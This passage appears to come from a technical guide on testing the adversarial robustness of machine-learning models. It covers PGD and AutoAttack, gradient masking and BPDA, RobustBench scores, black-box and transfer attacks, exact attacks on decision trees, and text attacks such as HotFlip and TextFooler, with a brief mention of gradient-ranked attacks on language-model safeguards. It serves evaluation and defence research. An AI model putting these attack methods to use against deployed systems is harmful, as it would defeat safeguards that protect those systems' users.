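Suppose a network fails on an image only if the change in the FGSM direction is between 3/255 and 6/255. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM tests only a change of 8/255, which the network handles correctly, so the tester records a success for the model. An attack that moves 2/255 at a time reaches 4/255 on its second step and finds the error.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works this way. It takes a small step, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and steps again:

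$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big),$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For the L∞ norm, the projection just clips each value to within ε of the original. For the L2 norm, it shrinks the whole change until its length is ε. (The name says "descent", though the attack climbs the loss.) *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives the same update for the basic iterative method, an earlier extension of FGSM. PGD usually adds a random starting point inside the norm ball.

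The whole test, for the L∞ norm, looks like this:

```
survivors = 0
for each test image x with correct label y:
    if classifier(x) is not y: go to the next image
    broken = no
    repeat R times, until broken:              # restarts
        z = x + random change between -ε and ε per value
        clip z to the range 0 to 1
        repeat T times, until broken:          # steps
            g = gradient of loss(z, y) with respect to z
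            z = z + α · sign(g)
            clip z to within ε of x, then to the range 0 to 1
            if classifier(z) is not y: broken = yes
    if not broken: survivors = survivors + 1
report survivors / number of test images
```

FGSM is the special case with one step, one run, no random start and α equal to ε.

The step size must suit the number of steps. With steps of 0.1/255 and T = 20, no pixel value can move more than 2/255 from its starting point, so an attack that starts from the original image uses at most a quarter of an 8/255 budget. Very large steps move values from one edge of the ball to the other and skip the points in between. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* mostly uses steps of 0.15ε and takes 20 of them in its white-box attacks. The total of 3ε is enough to move a value across the full 2ε width of the ball. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing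 framework, uses 100 steps, each about a quarter of the budget.

Restarts help because PGD can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though a damaging change exists elsewhere in the ball. If one run finds the damaging change for a given image with probability 0.3, at least one of ten independent runs finds it with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. However, more restarts take more computing time. Ten restarts of 100 steps each can take up to 1,000 gradients per image, or 10 million for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.

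A one-step attack can be a worthless test of a network that was trained against one. Adversarial training, the most common defence, alters the training images with an attack and trains the model to classify the altered copies correctly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for CIFAR-10 networks trained on plain FGSM images. At a budget of 4/255, they kept 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, a much stronger set of attacks. At 8/255, they kept 0.00%, despite 84.89% accuracy on clean images, because they had learned to resist only the one-step attack used in training.

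### Counting the survivors

The documentation for Croce and colleagues' RobustBench software includes an example run that tests an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 2019 on 50 images, with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Stage | Images broken | Still correct | Share of all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 46 | 92% |
| Repeated attack with the ordinary loss | 19 of 46 | 27 | 54% |
| Repeated attack with a different loss | 1 of 27 | 26 | 52% |

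Robust accuracy is a share of all test inputs, so the denominator includes the four images that the network got wrong before any attack. The later attack runs only on images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier one. This saves time, and an image counts as correct only if every attack fails on it. A plain PGD attack on the same 50 images left 29 correct, or 58%.

Taking the worst result per image is stricter than taking the lowest score of any one attack. Suppose attack A breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten and attack B breaks images 3 to 6. Accuracy is 60% under each attack alone, but the model classifies only four images correctly under both, so the combined score is 40%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports such a combined score over FGSM, PGD with 20 and with 100 steps, and the older, gradient-based Carlini-Wagner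 attack.

Some papers report the attack's success rate instead. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) define it as the share of inputs whose predicted label changes, and note that it equals one minus robust accuracy for a model with 100% clean accuracy. This conversion doesn't hold for other models. In the run above, the attacks broke 20 of 46 correctly classified images, a success rate of 43% on those images. Subtracting that rate from one gives 57%, but the robust accuracy is 52%.

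With 50 images, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. The same network scores 59.53% on the full leaderboard under a stronger set of attacks, so the lower figure of 52% comes from the small sample.

### Why the result is only an upper bound

An attack can miss damaging changes, so the true robust accuracy on the test images is at most the measured accuracy. The gap between the two depends on the strength of the attack, according to Djilani and colleagues.

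*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* also presents a model that scores 51.31% under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, at the same 8/255 budget. Reporting only the PGD result would have overstated the model's robust accuracy by at least 8.88 points.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof, for each image counted as robust, that no change inside the ball alters the network's answer. Such proofs are possible for some networks. A small five-layer network on the RobustBench leaderboard, trained to be easy to verify, has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy lies between these values, so AutoAttack missed an existing adversarial example for at most 0.4% of the images. But this network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and the most robust entries on the leaderboard come with no such proof.

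### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Testers who tune their own attacks can easily tune them badly, and a researcher who wants a new defence to succeed has little reason to look for better settings. Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack to remove most of these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD with the ordinary loss. APGD is a version of PGD that starts with large steps and shortens them when the loss stops improving.
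- APGD with a loss based on the ratio between differences in the classifier's scores, aimed at several wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label, and succeeds if that change fits in the budget.
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients.

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to models from many papers and publishes the scores. A fixed set of attacks can't suit every model, so Croce and colleagues accept only models that generally have nonzero gradients with respect to the input, give answers that don't depend on random choices, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

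The leaderboard also accepts lower scores from outsiders who design an attack for one particular model. It shows each model's AutoAttack score next to its best known score, which is the lowest from any accepted attack, and ranks models by the best known score. Some of the results are below, with the leading entries as of April 2026 for CIFAR-10 with the L∞ norm and May 2026 for the other tests.

| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
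|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues, published 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | Leader: Bartoldson and colleagues, published 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | Leader: a WideResNet-70-16 from 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
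| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | Leader: MIMIR, with a Swin-L network | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Even the best models lose a lot of accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack makes the best model misclassify 21% of the images it otherwise gets right. On ImageNet, with half the attack budget, the figure is 24%. The best ImageNet model leads the next one, which scores 59.56%, by only six of the 5,000 images used for evaluation.

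Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. The best score was already 65.87% in late 2020, according to an early version of the RobustBench leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. The current leader scores less than eight points higher, and its developers used 300 million extra synthetic training images, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) explains that training at that scale takes a lot of computation because the developer has to attack the model repeatedly while it learns. Bunzel (2026) points out in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. This may partly reflect what researchers choose to submit, so the top entry isn't necessarily the most robust model published.

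### Gradient masking

Gradient-based tests most often mislead because of gradient masking, in which the gradients don't help the attack find damaging changes even though such changes exist. The attack changes the image in unhelpful directions or not at all, so it fails on nearly every image and the tester wrongly reports that the model is robust.

Multiplying all the weights and the constant of the linear classifier from the start of this section by 1,000 masks its gradient. Every score keeps its sign, so the classifier gives the same answers as before, and the change that made it label the cat a dog still does so. But the cat's score is now 500, and the probability that the model gives to "dog" is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, so FGSM adds nothing to the image. A tester who relied on FGSM would wrongly report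 that the classifier had become robust.

This case is easy to fix, because the attack can use the gradient of the classifier's score instead of the gradient of the loss. AutoAttack's ratio of score differences also works, because multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the ratio. Masking caused by the network's structure is harder to get around. A step that rounds its input to a few fixed levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and a step that adds random noise makes the gradient point in a different direction each time it is computed. An attacker can then approximate the gradient on the backward pass or use an attack that doesn't need gradients.

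In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and none had a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of them completely and the seventh partly.

Several results should make a tester suspicious. Carlini and colleagues include them in their 2019 advice on evaluation.

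PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM under the same norm bound, because an attack with many steps can reach every image that FGSM can, and many more. If FGSM leaves 40% accuracy and PGD leaves 55%, either the later gradients point the wrong way or the step size is badly chosen.

If a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one, the gradients are misleading. The white-box attacker has all the information that the black-box attacker has, plus the gradients, so its attack should do at least as much damage.

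If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier has to give all the grey copies the same label, so on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size, true robust accuracy can be as high as 10% but no higher. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so true robust accuracy is zero for any classifier that doesn't give every image the same label. A measured accuracy of 30% at that budget would mean the attack had failed.

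The RobustBench leaderboard has two examples in which black-box methods exposed failures that AutoAttack had missed. One is k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest intermediate values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that small changes to the input make the gradient change abruptly. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, but fell to 7.40% under thirty restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack together with one run of APGD.

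Another entry adds a block based on differential equations to an existing adversarially trained network. The original network has a robust accuracy of 66.56%, and the extended one scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. But images made by attacking the original network reduced the extended network's accuracy to 64.20%, which is below the original's robust accuracy.

*Auto-ART* automates one of these checks, with a threshold of 0.15 for the difference between white-box and black-box results. If that means 15 percentage points of accuracy, neither of these two gaps would trigger it. A threshold that large catches severe gradient masking, but a defence that claims a five-point improvement needs a much finer check.

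The effect can be small but consistently misleading, as with MeanSparse, a more recent add-on for trained networks. MeanSparse removes small deviations of the network's internal features from their average, which probably also removes gradient information that the attack could use. The table combines AutoAttack scores from RobustBench and Bunzel with the best known scores from RobustBench and its software documentation, including the RobustBench entry for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes.

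| Test | Without MeanSparse | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, best known score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

MeanSparse seems to add between one and three points under AutoAttack in all five tests, but its best known scores are lower than those of the original networks in every one. For the L∞ tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, RobustBench credits the lower scores to APGD with an approximated backward pass. These results remove the evidence that MeanSparse helps, but they don't quite prove that it makes networks less robust, because the original networks haven't all been attacked as thoroughly.

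### Whether evaluations have become more reliable

AutoAttack's scores seem close to the true robust accuracy of ordinary adversarially trained networks. For 11 such models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the L∞ norm, the developers also ran an attack that targets each wrong label in turn, and it gave scores only 0.01 to 0.13 points lower than AutoAttack's. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack from 2024 lowered the leader's score from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. These extra attacks also follow gradients, so they could miss the same adversarial examples as AutoAttack. But AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and the provable bound on the small verified network shows that AutoAttack could have missed adversarial examples for only a few images there.

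AutoAttack is much less dependable for models with unusual parts, with errors ranging from about 2 to 11 points in the cases above. The best remedy is an attack designed for the specific defence, but this takes time and skill, and two testers may design different attacks, so RobustBench can't make it part of a standard test.

Reporting has improved too, though unevenly. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, from June 2026, gives AutoAttack results next to its own combined score and describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. Yet Bunzel's survey, from July 2026, names MeanSparse models as the most robust on all four of its leaderboards, with 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. These figures come from the AutoAttack column, which is the wrong one for ranking the models. By the best known scores, MeanSparse isn't first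 on any of the four leaderboards.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many qualities, uses a milder protocol than AutoAttack for a different reason. AutoAttack brings nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, so it can't separate them. This is a real problem, but a smaller budget would solve it better than a weaker attack. Scores at a smaller budget still estimate a worst case, whereas under a weak attack a model can rank higher just because its gradients are harder to follow.

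The study also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Ease of detection matters to someone who plans to put a detector in front of the model, but robust accuracy only concerns whether a damaging change exists. The linear example suggests that results should depend on resolution, since the same L∞ budget does more damage when there are more values to change. This dependence is a good reason not to compare scores across datasets.

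### The dispute over small norm balls

Even with better attacks, these tests may not be worth running. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argued that real attackers seldom face the restriction these tests impose, such as having to start from a given image and change each pixel by at most 3%. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a content filter can crop it, frame it, redraw it or pick another picture. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over.

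An attacker who can choose which image to submit may not need an attack algorithm. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench gets 6.3% of unaltered test images wrong, so the attacker can keep trying ordinary images until the model makes a mistake. Robust accuracy doesn't account for this option because it is measured with fixed starting images.

The norm ball also leaves out some harmless changes. Engstrom and colleagues noted that a slight rotation lies far outside it. A classifier could be right for every change within 8/255 and still fail when the camera tilts.

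Defenders of the tests mostly accept these points but reply, as Carlini and colleagues do in the advice mentioned above, that the ball is a minimal case. An attacker who can crop and redraw a picture can also adjust its pixels slightly, so a model that fails inside the ball cannot withstand that attacker. The ball is also precisely defined, which lets one group check another's claims. Such checks exposed most of the masked defences.

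The reply works well for images that arrive as files, because the attacker controls every pixel. It is weaker for a camera on a car, where an attacker who can only put stickers on a road sign can't set pixel values to within 1/255, because distance, lighting and camera noise will alter them. A model might therefore fail inside the ball and still be safe from that attacker. The reply also only justifies ruling out models with low scores for use against capable attackers, since a high score doesn't show that a model is secure.

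Some evidence suggests that the test is informative beyond its own set-up. Djilani and colleagues tried 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet models and found that the models built to withstand AutoAttack also resisted these better. Their attacks used the same L∞ budget of 4/255, however, so the result extends to attackers with less access but does not answer Gilmer's objection about the budget. Croce and colleagues defend research on norm balls partly for reasons largely unrelated to attackers, such as evidence that adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret and adapt better to new tasks.

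The dispute over the minimal case matters more because training a model to pass it tends to lower accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture. The adversarially trained models' clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average, with differences ranging from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. The average is rough because the ordinary models' scores come from published tables with varying training recipes. A loss of that size may be worth accepting for a filter that people are trying to fool. A developer whose system has to handle bad weather but no attackers would lose accuracy in clear weather to protect against a change that nobody is going to make.

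## When a gradient attack cannot be used

A norm-bounded gradient attack needs the model's weights, a useful gradient, an input that can change by tiny amounts and a differentiable loss. The change that the tester cares about must also be small in the chosen norm. Many systems don't meet all of these conditions. The tester can usually work around this, but sometimes the attack can't measure the kind of robustness the tester cares about.

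| Obstacle | Can a norm-bounded gradient attack still run? | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are closed | Only on a substitute model | Transfer from the substitute, or a search that uses the target's answers |
| The model has no useful gradient | Often, with an approximated gradient | An exact solver for decision trees, or a search by queries |
| The input is discrete, like text | Yes, but the result is usually not text | Gradients or scores that rank possible word swaps |
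| A person, a grader or a long task decides success | Only against a stand-in for the real criterion | A search that uses the verdicts |
| The change is not numerically small, like a paraphrase | No | Rewrites from a fixed list, or a search among rewrites |

### Closed weights

Most of the leading models of 2026 have closed weights, so outside testers can't compute their gradients. The tests they can run instead depend on what the interface returns.

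In a transfer attack, the tester runs PGD or a similar attack on a substitute model whose weights are available, then submits the altered image to the target model. This takes one query per image, but it works only if the two models make similar mistakes.

If the interface returns probabilities, the tester can run a score-based attack. One way is to estimate the gradient by raising one pixel value at a time and recording how the probability changes, which takes 3,073 queries per gradient for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,529 for an ImageNet photograph. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, skips this estimate and uses at most 5,000 queries per image.

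A decision-based attack needs only the predicted label. Most small changes leave the label as it was, so the search can't tell which of them help. The tester therefore starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as a heavily altered copy, and moves it towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong. Halving the remaining interval ten times locates the point where the label changes, with an error of about a thousandth of the starting distance. That point is usually still too far from the original to fit the perturbation budget, so the attack tries many small sideways moves to find a closer one. This can take thousands or tens of thousands of queries per image.

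Djilani and colleagues ran attacks of all these types on ImageNet classifiers with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The table gives the share of images whose label each attack changed. The AutoAttack figure for the ordinary network follows from that network's robust accuracy of 0.00% on RobustBench.

| Attack | What it uses from the target | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Swin-L |
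|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV (transfer) | Nothing | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| TREMBA (transfer, then queries) | Scores | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Square Attack | Scores | Over 40% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| SignFlip | Labels | 40% or less | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| AutoAttack | Weights | 100% | 43.8% | 26.0% |

A tester without the weights can find nearly as many failures in an ordinary network as a tester who has them. But even Square Attack finds only about a third of the failures that AutoAttack finds in the adversarially trained networks. Failed black-box attacks are therefore poor evidence of robustness, and a tester who relied on them would greatly overestimate how robust these models are. A successful black-box attack is still good evidence of a weakness.

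The success of a transfer attack also depends on how the substitute was trained. LGV and the other transfer attacks in the table used substitutes with ordinary training. When Djilani and colleagues switched to an adversarially trained substitute, the success rate of GHOST, another transfer attack, rose from 0.53% to 8.16% against Swin-L but fell from 49.36% to 17.95% against the ordinary ResNet-50. A tester who doesn't know how the developer trained the target should use both kinds of substitute and count an image as broken if the attack succeeds with either one.

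### Models without useful gradients

Some models have no useful gradient, even for a tester who has the whole program. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is above a threshold, and a tiny change to the input usually changes none of the results. The prediction is therefore constant almost everywhere and jumps at the thresholds. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which assign the label of the most similar training example, behave the same way. So do pipelines that look up documents or apply fixed rules before the model runs.

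If a system is a neural network except for a non-differentiable step, the tester can often still get a useful gradient. Carlini and colleagues suggest building a differentiable version of that step where possible. Otherwise, the tester can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. BPDA uses the real step to compute the prediction (the forward pass) and a smooth function that behaves similarly to compute the gradient (the backward pass).

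Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the network receives it. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5, and so does one at 0.53, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change the pixel. But rounding changes a value only slightly, so on the backward pass the tester can treat the output as equal to the input and apply the network's gradient at 0.5 to the pixel at 0.52. If that gradient is positive, the attack raises the pixel by 2/255 per step. After four steps the value is about 0.551, which rounds to 0.6, and the network receives a different image. The total change is 8/255, which is within the usual budget.

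The real rounding step has to stay in the forward pass. Without it, the first three steps would appear to make progress, although the defended network receives the same value after each of them. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. Even when the tester applies the method correctly, each step follows a slightly wrong gradient, so the attack often needs more steps.

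The method depends on finding a smooth function that resembles the real step. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that designing this function may take some guesswork. Treating the output as equal to the input works for rounding or noise removal, but not for a search engine that turns a question into a list of documents. In that case, the tester may have to use queries instead.

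For a decision tree, the tester can calculate the exact size of the smallest damaging change. The inputs that reach a given leaf fill a box whose sides are the thresholds along the path to that leaf. The tester measures the distance from the original input to every box with a wrong label and takes the shortest.

Suppose a decision tree for loan applications uses features on a scale from 0 to 1 and refuses an applicant only if income is below 0.40 and debt is above 0.60. An applicant with an income of 0.45 and a debt of 0.58 should be accepted. To be refused, this applicant's income would have to fall by more than 0.05 and their debt rise by more than 0.02. The L∞ norm counts only the largest change to any one feature, so the smallest change that causes a wrong refusal is just over 0.05. This figure is exact, not just an upper bound. The tree is therefore certain to accept this applicant under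 any change of up to 0.04.

Models in practice often combine many trees. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have about 10⁹⁰ combinations of leaves, too many to check one by one. A solver for mixed-integer programs (optimisation problems with some yes-or-no unknowns) can rule out large groups of combinations at once. It still gives an exact answer if it finishes, but it can take too long on large collections of trees.

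A classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest training example is easy to attack without gradients. The tester picks a training example whose label differs from the input's correct label and moves the input straight towards it. The classifier's answer must be wrong by the time the input reaches that example, and a binary search along the line finds a point where the answer changes. Repeating this with several such examples can find a smaller change to the input, though not necessarily the smallest.

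### Discrete inputs

A language model first turns each token (a word, part of a word or single character) into a list of numbers called an embedding. A tester with the weights can compute gradients with respect to these numbers and run PGD on them. The result can rarely be entered as text, because the vocabulary has a finite number of embeddings and a small step away from one of them almost always ends at a point that matches no token.

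Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient to choose between real tokens instead. They represent each character as a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 for the character in use and 0 everywhere else. Replacing character a with character b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. If $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradients of the loss with respect to those two entries, then the estimated effect of the swap is

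$$\Delta L\approx g_b-g_a.$$

Suppose the gradient at one position is −0.2 for the current letter "d", 0.4 for "e" and 1.1 for "P". Changing "d" to "e" should raise the loss by about 0.6, and changing it to "P" by about 1.3, so "P" ranks first. In an example from the HotFlip paper, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news story about Soweto changed a classifier's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%.

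The ranking saves a great deal of computation. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible single-character swaps. Testing them all takes 13,800 runs of the model, while HotFlip estimates all their effects from one forward and one backward pass. The estimates are rough because replacing a character is not a small step, and the gradient may be quite different after it. HotFlip therefore uses beam search, keeping several promising sequences of changes and recalculating the gradient after each change.

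The attack fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of texts while altering at most 10% of each text's characters, even when only wrong answers with at least 90% confidence counted as successes. People's median accuracy was only slightly lower on the altered texts (85.71%) than on the originals (87.49%).

HotFlip ranks character swaps by gradient, but it limits the number of characters changed rather than the size of a numerical change. Later attacks on the safeguards of language models also ranked swaps by gradient.

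TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), does a similar job without gradients. It is designed for interfaces that return the probability of each label.

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. If "superb" takes it from 0.90 to 0.55 and "food" takes it from 0.90 to 0.88, then "superb" is the more important word. If a deletion changes the predicted label, the word gets extra weight.
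2. Starting with the most important word, collect up to 50 near-synonyms. Common function words such as "the" stay as they are.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech or change the meaning of the sentence too much, as measured by another model.
4. Submit the remaining versions. If any of them changes the label, keep the one closest in meaning to the original and stop.
5. Otherwise, keep the replacement that lowers the correct label's probability most, and go on to the next word.

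The table gives the results for BERT, with the average number of queries per text.

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before and after | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0%, 11.5% | 166 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0%, 6.6% | 827 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9%, 13.6% | 1,134 |
| News articles, real or fake | 885 | 97.8%, 19.3% | 4,403 |

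These results are from 2019 and are little guide to how well current models would do, but the query counts are still useful for estimating how long an attack would take. Attacking 1,000 reviews as long as Yelp's takes about 827,000 queries, or 23 hours at ten queries per second.

The scores make the attack much stronger. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on the short film reviews instead of 11.5%. Even that weaker version used scores to choose among the synonyms.

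The limits on permissible changes may matter more than the type of access. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried HotFlip on whole words, with strict rules to preserve meaning and at most two replacements per sentence. They fooled the classifier on only 41 film-review sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. On similar film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a network of the same design from 78.0% to 2.8% by changing about 15% of the words. TextFooler had less access to the model but succeeded on far more texts, probably because its rules were looser. Many of its successes may not be valid, as the AdvGLUE annotators found.

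Adversarial text can also transfer between models, but less reliably than the results for ordinary image classifiers might suggest. Jin and colleagues took texts that had fooled one model and tested them on two others. Depending on the pair of models, 10% to 25% of the long film reviews also fooled the second model, as did 32% to 51% of the short sentence pairs used for natural language inference.

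### Verdicts instead of a loss

For a classifier, the tester can calculate the loss from the model's output and the correct label, but many tasks have no formula for the loss. A person decides whether a summary is fair, a grading program marks an essay, or a set of tests passes or fails after a coding agent has worked for ten minutes. These results have no usable gradient with respect to the input, even if the tester has all the model's weights.

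The tester can attack a stand-in loss instead, such as the probability that the model gives to one reference answer. But that probability also falls when the model switches to a different, equally good wording. A successful attack may therefore cause no real failure, so somebody still has to judge the new answers. A failed attack doesn't rule out a real failure either.

*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) deals with a milder case, attacks on models that predict how long patients will survive. The usual score for these models is the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. Suppose one patient died after 10 days and another after 40, and the model predicts 12 and 30. Raising the first prediction from 12 to 29 doesn't change the score, but raising it to 31 puts the pair in the wrong order. The score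 is flat and then jumps, like the output of a decision tree.

The program searches on the predicted survival time because it changes more gradually than the score. The input is also discrete, since the smallest possible change to a patient's record is a whole medical code for a diagnosis, drug or procedure. The program tries removing, replacing or adding codes, and ranks these changes by their effect on the prediction and by how similar the record remains. This works because the score is based on an underlying number, which a person's judgment of "acceptable" or "not acceptable" does not provide.

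A tester who sees only verdicts can still search, as in a decision-based attack, but the search can be very slow. For a single starting input, a thousand attempts at a ten-minute task, run one after another, take almost seven days.

Grader mistakes are a further problem. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 2% of good answers, and a search tries 100 harmless rewrites of a question. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The same mistakes would lower the average score over the 100 rewrites by only about two points. A tester who uses the grader's verdicts to search for failures therefore has to recheck any that are reported, preferably with a different grader.

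### Changes that are not small numbers

Some changes that preserve a sentence's meaning don't fit in a small norm ball. "I would come back" and "Honestly, I would come back" express the same opinion, but the extra word moves every later word one place along. Every position then holds a different word, so the embeddings differ greatly when compared position by position. A budget large enough to include this sentence will also include many sentences with other meanings.

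La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that the notion of robustness used for images suits language badly. They distinguish local continuous robustness, which requires the model's answer to stay the same for every point within ε of the text's embedding, from local discrete robustness, which requires this only for the points within ε that correspond to real words. Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness because it covers all the same points.

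They make three objections. First, nearly all points in the ball correspond to no word, but an error at any of them counts against the model. Suppose "film" is 0.3 from "movie" in the embedding space, and the model is right for both words but wrong at a point 0.2 from "movie" that corresponds to no word. The largest ball around "movie" in which the model is always right then has a radius below 0.2, so it excludes "film" even though the model is right for that word.

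Second, both versions cover only replacing or deleting individual words. A model may pass the test on "the movie was good" and every nearby substitution, such as "the film was nice", but still fail on "an enjoyable thriller".

Third, words with opposite meanings can be close together in the embedding space, because embeddings reflect the contexts in which words occur. "Good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, so a ball around "good" may include "bad". The test would then require a sentiment classifier to give both words the same label.

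Their alternative, semantic robustness, starts from a linguistic rule such as negation. A program or a person applies the rule to produce new texts, each with its own correct answer. The model's average performance on the new texts must be at least p − τ, where p is its normal performance and τ is a small allowance. Because the correct answer may change, this definition covers tests of meaning, such as TextFlint's RevTgt, as well as tests of stability.

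To show that the two kinds of robustness differ, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained small sentiment classifiers to resist all changes within an L∞ ball around each embedding, then tested them on negation, mixed opinions and sarcasm. Neither this training nor ordinary training was consistently better. In one type of network, training for L∞ robustness lowered accuracy on mixed opinions from 47% to below 30%. In another, it raised accuracy on negation from 38% to 50% or 47%, depending on the budget, which is still no better than guessing between two answers.

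This experiment is weaker than the argument. The budgets were 0.001 and 0.01, while the embedding space was about 3.17 across, so the balls were probably too small to contain any other word. Training on them could hardly have taught the networks anything about language. One of the negation templates also labels sentences like "This horror movie is not very bad" as positive, which many readers would dispute. BERT scored 79% on the same negation test without any training on norm balls, so the poor results may be due more to the small networks than to the notion of robustness.

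The objections to norm balls don't depend on these results, but they are not equally strong. The first and third can be addressed by testing real words and checking the answers, as HotFlip and TextFooler try to do. A ball can also be convenient for proofs, since a single proof covers every word replacement inside it. The second objection can't be addressed this way, so a norm-bounded gradient attack is the wrong test of whether a model copes with paraphrases, however much access the tester has.

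The lack of a formula for the verdict also nearly rules out a gradient attack, because the tester can attack only a substitute for it. Closed weights and missing gradients are less fundamental obstacles, since the norm ball still describes a meaningful set of changes and the tester can search it in other ways. When the input is discrete, the usual attack on embeddings doesn't test text that people could submit, but gradients can still help the tester choose which tokens to replace.

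### What a prepared test set needs

Despite these obstacles, a tester can still run a prepared set of altered inputs, as long as they can submit each input, read the output and decide whether it is right. TextFlint, by Gui and colleagues, keeps the two approaches separate. Its transformations never query the target model, so a tester can produce all the rewritten texts before choosing which model to test. Its 16 attack recipes, which come from the TextAttack toolkit, need the target's prediction scores.

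The scores are easy to get from a language model with open weights. Dubrovsky and colleagues ran three models on their own machines and read the probabilities of the answer letters A to D, which the TextAttack recipes used to guide their search.

The closed service that labels customer reviews returns only "positive" or "negative". TextFooler can't run on it as designed, because deleting one word seldom changes the label, so most words would appear equally unimportant. HotFlip needs the model's weights, so it can't run on the service directly.

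With a prepared set, a tester could apply ten transformations to each of 1,000 reviews and submit the originals and the altered versions in at most 11,000 queries. TextFooler would need about 75 times as many queries for 1,000 reviews of Yelp's length, if the service did return scores. The tester could also count how many reviews keep the right label in all ten versions, which gives a worst-case result for those ten transformations.

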